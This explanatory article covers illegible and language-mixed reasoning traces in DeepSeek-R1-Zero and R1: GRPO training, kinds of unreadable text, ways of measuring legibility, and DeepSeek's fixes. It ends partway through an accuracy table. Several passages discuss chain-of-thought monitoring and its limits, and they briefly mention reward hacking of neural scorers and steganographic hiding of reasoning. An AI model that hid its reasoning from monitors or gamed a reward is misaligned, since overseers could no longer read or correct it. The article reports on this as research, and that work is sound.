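# Illegible and language-mixed reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

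## Reasoning traces and training on outcomes alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. This written working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on January 20, 2025 and let anyone download it. Its paper on the two models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1-Zero as very good at mathematics and code but hard to read, with traces that sometimes combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 partly to fix these problems.

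Researchers have since argued about where the unreadable text comes from, how much of it there is, and whether it is useful to the models. Those arguments depend on how a language model produces text and what DeepSeek rewarded.

### Tokens, sampling and the trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or Chinese characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. A long answer takes thousands of draws, and no later step deletes a bad one. A Chinese word drawn in the middle of an English sentence therefore stays there, and every later probability depends on it.

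A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. If one token is ten times as likely as another at T = 1, it is a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5 and only about three times as likely at T = 2. In the limit as T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

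Reasoning models can write poorly when the sampling temperature is too low or too high. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding made long outputs more repetitive, so it tested its models at a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. Its model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output. The model card for *QwQ-32B*, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, suggests sampling from only the 20 to 40 most likely tokens to filter out rare ones. It also warns that too high a repetition penalty can cause occasional language mixing. The same model can therefore write cleaner or messier text depending on its sampling settings, so anyone who finds a strange passage in a trace needs to check those settings first.

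The model generates the reasoning trace by this same process, token by token. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a short prompt that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and only these tags separate the two. The whole trace then serves as input for everything after it, including the answer.

A trace can help a model compute its answer. The model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute per token, and the results of the last layers can reach the first layers only through the token that is written down. To multiply 37 by 48, for example, a model might write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, then that 37 × 2 is 74, then subtract to get 1,776. By the last step, both intermediate results are in the text and the model only has to subtract. Without them, it would have to do the whole multiplication at once. Text whose content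 the model needs in this way is load-bearing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. That finding is about whole traces, so a trace of ten thousand tokens could be necessary overall and still contain long stretches that the model doesn't need.

### Rewarding the answer

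In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a program checks the final answer of each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the attempts with correct answers more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write worked solutions.

DeepSeek's algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company introduced in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In R1-Zero's training each step took 32 questions and sampled 16 outputs for each, at a temperature of 1. Every output got a reward r. GRPO then compares each output with the others in its group (the outputs for the same question) and computes its advantage A:

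$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of outputs in the group, here 16, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. If four of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The exact values depend on which convention for the standard deviation the programmer uses (*OR Else*, 2026). If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

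When only one of the 16 succeeds, its advantage rises to about +3.87. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions with little variation in correctness. Training therefore very strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question, including any peculiarities in its trace.

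Under what *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token in an output receives that output's advantage. The decisive step in a proof, a false start that the model later dropped and a stray word in another language all get the same advantage if they appear in the same output. Training then raises the probability of each token in outputs that scored above their group's average and lowers it in outputs that scored below.

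The same paper also describes a finer-grained scheme, process supervision, in which a second neural network scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. This did better than scoring the outcome alone in a test on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. DeepSeek nevertheless left it out of R1-Zero's training. It argued that over a long training run, models learn to exploit a neural scorer's errors and get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. The choice is easy to defend, but it affected readability by removing the only component that would have had to process the reasoning.

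### What the reward leaves open

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. Simple programs computed the accuracy reward. For mathematics, they compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, they checked whether the model's code passed a set of tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside the designated tags. Once every output in a group does this, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out of the advantage, which then depends only on accuracy.

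Neither part of the reward depends on the words between the tags. For example, one trace for a question might be in plain English, another might switch to Chinese for several paragraphs, and a third might contain a meaningless string of symbols halfway through. If all three end in the right answer, they receive the same reward and the same advantage, and the update makes the Chinese paragraphs and the symbols more probable along with everything else. Over many samples, these effects should roughly cancel out, unless such passages appear more often in right outputs than in wrong ones, by chance or because they help.

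DeepSeek deliberately left the wording of the reasoning free and constrained only the layout of the output. *DeepSeek-R1* explains this choice with the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores, and that training without them may produce better ones. Over the course of training, R1-Zero's traces grew far longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

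One other term in the GRPO objective does affect wording. It penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference model writes ordinary prose, the penalty favors ordinary prose. This effect was weak for R1-Zero. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained. Over a run of 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore mostly compared R1-Zero with recent versions of itself, and each new reference model included the habits R1-Zero had picked up by then. DeepSeek's stated aim was to balance stability with room for exploration over thousands of training steps.

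The lack of any rule about wording explains why unreadable text could survive in R1-Zero's training, but not why it appeared. A reward that ignores wording favors neither readable nor unreadable text, and the model started from ordinary human writing. The sample trace that DeepSeek chose to publish, from a partly trained version, is easily followed algebra in English, interrupted by "Wait, wait. Wait." The unreadable text must therefore have some further cause, which could be chance, a side effect of the algorithm, or some advantage to the model in writing that way.

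### The models and how they are related

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. "Base" means that it had no further training as an assistant, unlike DeepSeek-V3, the assistant version.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

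To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning (fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate). It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, fine-tuned again on broader material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 was built from the same base model as R1-Zero rather than from R1-Zero itself, although DeepSeek made the first set of examples by cleaning up R1-Zero's outputs. R1-Zero was trained almost purely on outcomes, while R1 had been taught to write for people, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

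DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1. It made them by fine-tuning existing models, four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, on 800,000 text samples it had curated with R1. Their names often include "R1", but they are different networks that learned to imitate R1's style of reasoning.

QwQ-32B, also from Alibaba, does not descend from R1 in this way. Alibaba (2025) announced it in March 2025 and described a similar training method, reinforcement learning using rule-based checks of the answers and a general reward model. The model is about a twentieth of R1's size and runs on consumer-grade hardware, so it is convenient for experiments, and researchers have used it for several of the main tests of illegible reasoning. *QwQ-32B-Preview*, which Qwen released in November 2024, is a separate model. Its model card lists unexpected switching between languages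 first among its limitations, so the problem was not unique to DeepSeek's models.

| Model | Maker and release | Starting point | Training after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek, December 2024 | None | Prediction of web pages and e-books |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning |
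| Six distilled models | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on samples curated with R1 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba, March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

Stronger models have long since overtaken R1, but researchers still study it because it is open. DeepSeek published the weights (the values of all the parameters) under a license that permits almost any use, and the model shows its full trace. An outsider can therefore read every token, change the temperature, cut a passage out of the trace and let the model continue without it, or prevent it from writing Chinese. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, said that unless companies share much of the process behind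 their systems, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether those systems pose risks.

### Why it matters whether people can read the trace

Safety researchers hope to catch a model's bad intentions by reading its reasoning. If a model has to work out in writing how to cheat on a task, a monitor (a person or another program that reads the trace) may see the plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. A readable trace may still misrepresent what determined the answer. But the approach fails if the monitor cannot follow the text, and nothing in R1-Zero's training ensured that its reasoning would be readable.

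## What counts as illegible reasoning, and how it is measured

Researchers call reasoning traces "illegible" for several reasons. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports "illegible reasoning" in a few training environments for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether that means Chinese sentences, random characters or very terse notes. The difference matters because a translator can make Chinese sentences readable in seconds, but nobody can do that for random characters.

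### Four kinds of unreadable text

Two questions sort most of the strange passages that researchers have published. Who could read this? And does each word keep its ordinary meaning?

Language mixing is the use of a language other than the prompt's, or switching between languages within the trace. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, where a model is asked how many of the first 100 positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that any such number is a multiple of 60. It then writes 接下来 ("next"), checks in Chinese that 120 is too large, and concludes in English that only one number qualifies. Anyone who knows both languages can follow this, and every word has its dictionary meaning.

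Garbled text consists of unrelated words, word fragments and symbols that form no sentence in any language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) quotes one of R1's traces on a chemistry question: "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Most of these words are ordinary English, but they don't form a statement. Researchers dispute whether R1 itself or a badly configured server was responsible for such text.

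Compressed shorthand is clipped and ungrammatical, but its words keep their ordinary meaning. Jose's article gives an example from a programming task: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A programmer who had seen the task could probably read this easily, while someone who hadn't would understand the words but not what the model has to implement.

In vocabulary drift, ordinary words take on new meanings or become unusually frequent over the course of training. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) points to o3's use of "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning. Most readers would guess this meaning because it is close to the ordinary one. The word "marinade" appears 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in normal human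 text, and nobody has shown what, if anything, it means there.

| Kind | Who could read it? | Does each word keep its ordinary meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | Anyone who knows the languages | Yes |
| Garbled text | Nobody | The words form no statement |
| Compressed shorthand | Someone who knows the task | Yes |
| Vocabulary drift | Someone who has studied many of the model's traces, if anyone | Not always, and some words are far too frequent |

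Garbled text and vocabulary drift are the hardest categories to tell apart. One of o3's traces contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow". This could be vocabulary drift, if "vantage" has a settled private meaning that a reader could learn from other traces, or it could be garbled text made from a few frequently used words. A reader can't tell which from one passage alone. The two tend to look different, though. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) describes R1's garbled passages as "token soup", which looks almost as if each token were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The strange passages in o3's traces keep repeating the same few English words.

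Other typologies overlap with these four kinds but serve different purposes. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* groups compression, language mixing, jargon and "alien language" as linguistic drift, and separates them from steganography, in which a trace looks normal but carries a hidden message. It has no separate category for garbled text, probably because it covers ways a model's reasoning might be hidden, and garbled text may involve no reasoning at all. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) has a similar list of three forms: a new language, steganography, and reasoning with concepts alien to humans. It treats o3's vocabulary as a distinct dialect.

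*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) classifies traces by the role the text plays. In encoded reasoning, the model's progress depends on conventions beyond the normal meaning of the words, such as a codebook. In internalised reasoning, the model reasons in its internal computation while it writes the trace, without putting that reasoning into words. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer before the trace or early in it, and the rest of the trace justifies that answer. Internalised and post-hoc reasoning can both occur in traces written in flawless English.

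1a3orn sorts by cause and proposes six, any of which might operate together:

- The new language is more efficient for the task.
- The strange words are accidental by-products that training reinforced because they happened to accompany good reasoning.
- Filler text moves the model away from a line of thought in which it was stuck.
- The model is deliberately hiding its reasoning.
- The language drifts at random, as it might among people on an isolated island.
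- Two learned habits conflict and produce incoherent output.

1a3orn finds deliberate hiding implausible unless training acts on the content of the trace, and thinks researchers have focused too much on the idea that strange language is a better tool for thinking. Choosing between these hypotheses takes experiments, but a reader can usually tell which of the four kinds a passage belongs to by looking at it, so it makes sense to classify passages first.

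### Legibility, faithfulness and load-bearing text

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a reasoning trace. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects what determined the model's answer, and with whether the model needed the text to reach that answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, has a rubric for grading traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The rubric includes invented traces that show how the two can differ. They all address the same question, asked in English: how long is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4? The final answer is always 5.

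| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| The equations alone, with no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
| One line that takes the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream about clouds shaped like the right expressions | 2 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to a made-up theorem that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

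The German derivation may be how the model reached 5, so a trace can score 0 for legibility even if it is faithful and the answer depends on it. The trace with the made-up theorem is easy to read, but it ends at 2.92 and the model answers 5, so its last lines can't have determined the answer. A model that has memorized the 3-4-5 triangle from its training data could answer without a trace, in which case its answer wouldn't depend even on the clear English derivation.

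It is also hard to tell from the text of a real trace which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a reasoning step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, which they estimated by sampling many continuations. They then asked judge models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges did only slightly better than a baseline that used only how common important steps are. A reader can therefore understand every step in a trace and still have only a rough idea of which ones the model needed.

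### Hard cases

A coherent Chinese sentence in an English trace is language mixing, but its legibility depends on the reader. It may look like noise to someone who knows no Chinese. Under the rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a trace entirely in another language scores 0 and a mixture scores 2. The paper assumes that the person who wrote the prompt will be the first to read the trace, and says a monitor should flag any unexpected change of language. It acknowledges that this rule may not suit translation tasks or models that reason mainly in one dominant language. A team with Chinese-speaking staff or a translation program could just as reasonably score the same sentence as fully legible.

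Dense chemical notation belongs to none of the four kinds, though it can look garbled to an outsider. SMILES, for instance, writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters, so ethanol becomes CCO and larger molecules become long strings of letters, digits and brackets. Each symbol has a standard meaning, so a chemist can read these strings.

Repetition is a separate problem. A trace that checks the same equation five times in complete sentences is inefficient, and the reader may get bored or lose track of the reasoning, but each sentence is still clear. Counting such a trace together with garbled text would be misleading.

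The most awkward case is a nonsense word inside a sound argument. R1's trace on the chemistry question includes the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where D is deuterium and "benz Sibelius" should be benzyne, the intermediate in the reaction. A chemist can still correct the phrase and follow the argument.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* has more extreme examples from a small model distilled from R1, which the researchers trained further at an unusually high sampling temperature. One trace is full of scraps of code, emoji and several scripts, but in it the model correctly subtracts $240 from $800 and divides the remaining $560 by $80 to get seven weeks. Since the trace is neither wholly legible nor wholly illegible, researchers have to label particular stretches of text and measure how much of the trace they take up.

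### Counting languages

Language mixing is the easiest kind to measure, because a program can detect it. One measure is the number of switches between languages, and another is the share of tokens outside the prompt's language. The two measures can rank traces in opposite orders. An English trace of 1,000 tokens that contains one Chinese paragraph of 200 tokens has two switches, one in and one out, and a share of 20%. Another English trace of the same length, with 20 single Chinese tokens scattered through it, has 40 switches but a share of only 2%. The second trace looks much stranger, but a reader who knows no Chinese would probably miss less of it.

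Language detection is also prone to errors. A program can reliably separate Chinese characters from Latin letters because they occupy different ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. English and French are harder to tell apart because they share an alphabet and many tokens, and formulas don't belong to any language.

Wang and colleagues used a measure based on entropy, which is higher the more evenly a trace is spread over several languages. They split each trace into lines and ran a language-identification program, fastText, on each one. When the program's confidence was below 0.5, they marked the line as unknown. Such lines usually mixed languages or consisted mostly of symbols. From the proportion p of lines in each language, they computed

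$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For traces that are 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French, the three terms are 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.361 and 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three languages is about 1.10, when they are evenly split, and a single language gives 0. On logic puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 with English prompts and 0.48 with French ones.

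If a model answers an English prompt with a trace entirely in Chinese, the entropy is 0, even though none of the reasoning is in the prompt's language. Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the lines, so a trace with one long Chinese block scores the same as one that constantly alternates between languages in the same proportions. A single Chinese word in an English line may not be counted. Wang and colleagues also averaged the proportions over all traces in a dataset before calculating the entropy, so a dataset with half its traces wholly in English and half wholly in Chinese would score 0.69, even though no trace mixed languages. Entropy works best alongside the share of text outside the prompt's language.

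### Scores from a judge model

No simple program can count garbled text, shorthand or drifting vocabulary, so researchers usually have another language model grade the trace. Jose did this for 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. The excerpts he published from R1's reasoning on the chemistry question illustrate the scoring scale.

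| Score | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 3 | "So unless dimerization occurs." |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "SO sulfuric Isaac get earlierDeut runzálló" |
| 8 | "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot" |

Jose considers text that scores above 5 pretty difficult to monitor. Even text at the top of this range still contains relevant words, and the excerpt that scored 8 also contains the model's answer, 2.

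Judges do detect severe damage. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the Google DeepMind team deliberately corrupted traces that had led to correct answers, for instance by encoding them as strings of characters, rewriting them in a fictional language or replacing words with nonsense. The average legibility score, as a percentage of the maximum, fell from almost 100% to between 0 and 50%, depending on the method. The choice of judge had a modest effect. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the score for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B from 97.3% to 93.6% and R1's from 99.2% to 97.8%, but the ranking of the five models tested did not change. This is a fairly weak test of agreement, because both judges come from the same company and used the same detailed rubric.

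Mild cases are harder to grade. nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment on R1 with a different inference provider, again with GPT-4o as the judge, and read the judge's comments on the three traces that scored highest, at 5. The judge criticized one trace for chemical notation that might confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES, another for convoluted chemical names, and the third for repetitive explanations. nostalgebraist found none of them illegible in any meaningful sense. Jose has since acknowledged feedback that the grader inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. A trace can therefore score 5 for text like "benz Sibelius" or for a correct formula.

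L. Bernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026) describes difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using judges to detect it. In a comment on Jose's article, Bernick said that scores didn't appear very consistent between judge models and might reflect the presence of Chinese tokens, even ones that were coherent in context. Marking down coherent Chinese fits the Google DeepMind rubric, which penalizes foreign text on purpose, but a study of garbled text needs a judge that doesn't.

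Bernick's suspicion about Chinese fits a broader result. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores judge models give differ greatly and systematically between languages. A judge can have this bias even if it ranks pairs of answers accurately. When researchers keep only the items that score above a threshold, the share that passes can differ hugely between languages. Studies of illegibility often report the share of traces above a threshold, so they could have the same problem.

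Some judge prompts also combine several properties. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the judge gave a single score from 0 to 100 for non-English text, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and verbosity, so a drop in the score could come from Chinese, nonsense or wordiness. Bernick thinks judge scores are useful as a first filter but may not be precise enough to show whether the model's answer depends on the illegible text. That seems right, so someone still has to read the flagged passages and record what kind of text they contain.

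### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether a weaker model can use the text, rather than asking for an opinion about it. Their motive is partly safety, since a cheap, weak model may have to monitor a stronger one.

They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They split each trace into sentences and showed the beginning of it to a weak model, which then had up to 1,024 tokens to continue the reasoning and answer. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings until the weak model had the whole trace. Two small models played this part, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy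 over all these cut-off points:

$$\mathrm{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

μ(x) is the share of correct answers the weak model gives after seeing the first x% of a trace, and X is the set of cut-off points. A trace scores well if it helps the weak model early and keeps helping. A second score, second-order transfer utility, measures how evenly the weak model's first correct answers are spread along the trace. It is low when the useful content comes all at once, as when the strong model gives the answer in its first sentence.

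R1 came third of the 12 models on the main score and tenth on the second, and its traces were the second longest. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first on the main score and QwQ-32B fourth. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models write the least transferable traces, reporting a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and the main score. The ranking only partly supports this, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which came first and third on the main score, tied for third in accuracy at 70%.

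Length appears to explain only part of the ranking. Longer traces tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but the ranking after statistically adjusting for length still correlated at 0.73 with the original. The two weak models also produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.90.

The score is somewhat relevant to monitoring. In a further test, weak models judged whether a trace's reasoning was correct. On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that small models lack the facts to check such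 reasoning, however well it is laid out.

Transfer utility also differs from the legibility of individual sentences. A trace in short, clear English that skips steps will score badly, which makes the measure closer to coverage. A Chinese passage may not lower the score if the weak model can read Chinese, and garbled text may lower it only slightly if the weak model can ignore it. R1's high rank shows that small models could use its traces well on questions that all 12 models had answered correctly. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, who might have found the same traces much harder to follow.

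## How DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable

### What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek published no legibility score or count of language switches for R1-Zero. It described the problem in a few sentences, and their wording changed between the two versions of its paper. *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 version, says R1-Zero's output is "often not suitable for reading". Eight months later, in the peer-reviewed *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the model "occasionally" combined English and Chinese in one response. These descriptions could both be true if language mixing was only one of several faults, but the January version names just one other, which is not garbled text but a lack of markdown (simple codes for headings, bold type and so on) to highlight the answer for users.

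DeepSeek also published very little R1-Zero text for readers to judge. Its showcase trace, an algebra solution that includes "Wait, wait. Wait.", contains no Chinese. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether R1-Zero mixed languages in one trace out of five or one out of five hundred.

In the Hugging Face thread *readability and language mixing issues*, a user called unakar asked for evidence of the problem after testing many samples and finding them quite normal. Another user replied that they had run into mixed languages. Neither gave a trace, a prompt or a temperature, so the exchange is weaker evidence than the counts researchers have since made with DeepSeek's public models.

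DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English data. That would explain why the two languages were Chinese and English, but not why the model switched between them partway through a problem.

### Rewriting R1-Zero's traces

To make R1 readable, DeepSeek first gave V3-Base some readable reasoning to imitate. It called these examples cold-start data, because the model learned from them before any reinforcement learning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how the company made them:

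1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero, at a temperature of 1.0.
2. Programs discarded every trace with a wrong final answer. For mathematics, they compared answers using SymPy, a software library for symbolic algebra. Other rules caught traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style.
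4. A language model received these rewritten traces as examples and rewrote more traces in the same way.
5. Annotators checked the results again.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's assistant model, refined the wording and layout. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." A trace written entirely in Chinese for an English question would pass the earlier filter for mixed languages and still need translating. The filter may also have let light mixing through.

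DeepSeek didn't report what share of R1-Zero's traces the filter flagged for mixed languages, which would have directly measured how often the problem occurred on these questions. The procedure suggests that R1-Zero wrote many readable traces, since DeepSeek could sample several per question and keep the good ones.

R1-Zero usually gave only a result after its reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution for each example. DeepSeek told DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps. R1 learned this two-part format, so its users get a long trace followed by a tidy explanation. For trivial questions such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the whole response, including a trace of a sentence or two.

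Because of the rewriting, V3-Base learned from an edited version of the text that R1-Zero had used to reach its answers. R1's way of reasoning therefore comes partly from annotators and DeepSeek-V3, as well as from reinforcement learning.

### A reward for staying in one language

The cold start did not stop language mixing. DeepSeek found that it often came back during the reinforcement learning that followed, particularly when the training questions were in several languages. In response, the company added the language consistency reward, which is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

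$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Guo and colleagues added this language reward directly to the rest of the reward. For example, if the question is in English and the trace has 900 English words and 100 Chinese words, the language reward is 900/1,000 = 0.9. A correct answer adds an accuracy reward of 1, for a sum of 1.9. This sum and the comparison below leave out the format reward.

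| Answer | Trace | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | 900 English words, 100 Chinese | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Right | All Chinese | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | All English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A right answer reached entirely in Chinese therefore earns no more reward than a wrong answer reached entirely in English. The penalty for a few Chinese words is very small compared with the reward for a right answer.

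Small differences in the language reward can still have a large effect because GRPO scales rewards within each group. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right, so the model would learn nothing from them without the language reward. If eight of the traces are entirely in English and the other eight are 98% English, their rewards are 2.00 and 1.98. The mean is 1.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the whole update for that question comes from the 2% difference in language. The same happens when all 16 answers are wrong, and training then reinforces the wrong answers whose traces stay in English.

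The reward only addresses language mixing. R1's "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" would score close to 1 for an English question, since nearly every word is English. Clipped shorthand and familiar words whose meanings have drifted would also get the full reward. The formula also doesn't specify how to count words in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between them, or how to treat equations and code.

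All of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, so the reward never targeted any other language. Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that R1 may reason and even answer in English when a user writes in a third language. They suspect V3-Base's training data caused this too, but the choice of questions probably contributed.

### Filtering again, and the last round of training

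DeepSeek next used this partly trained model to produce a much larger set of examples. It sampled several responses to each question, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, almost all of them on mathematics and programming. The programming samples averaged about 7,400 tokens and the mathematics samples about 6,100.

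DeepSeek said it added this filter because the model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", even after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples and training with the language reward. DeepSeek did not report how many traces it threw out or what the chaotic ones looked like.

DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these 600,000 samples, plus about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. R1 could therefore pick up the earlier model's habits only from traces that had passed the filter. Rules could catch mixed languages and awkward layout fairly easily, but a garbled English sentence in the middle of a correct solution might have got through, because none of the listed criteria targeted it.

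A final round of reinforcement learning kept the language reward. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for this round after finding that higher temperatures produced incoherent text. So after two rounds of fine-tuning on selected examples, the model could still lose coherence at a temperature that DeepSeek had used in earlier rounds without reporting this problem.

This round also included reward models, which are neural networks that score responses to general questions. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek had trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. Unlike R1-Zero's reward, R1's could therefore depend on the trace's content as well as its language.

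### Accuracy at each stage

DeepSeek tested the model after every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the AIME, a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad (CNMO), the GPQA Diamond science questions, and the LiveCodeBench programming problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| V3-Base after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
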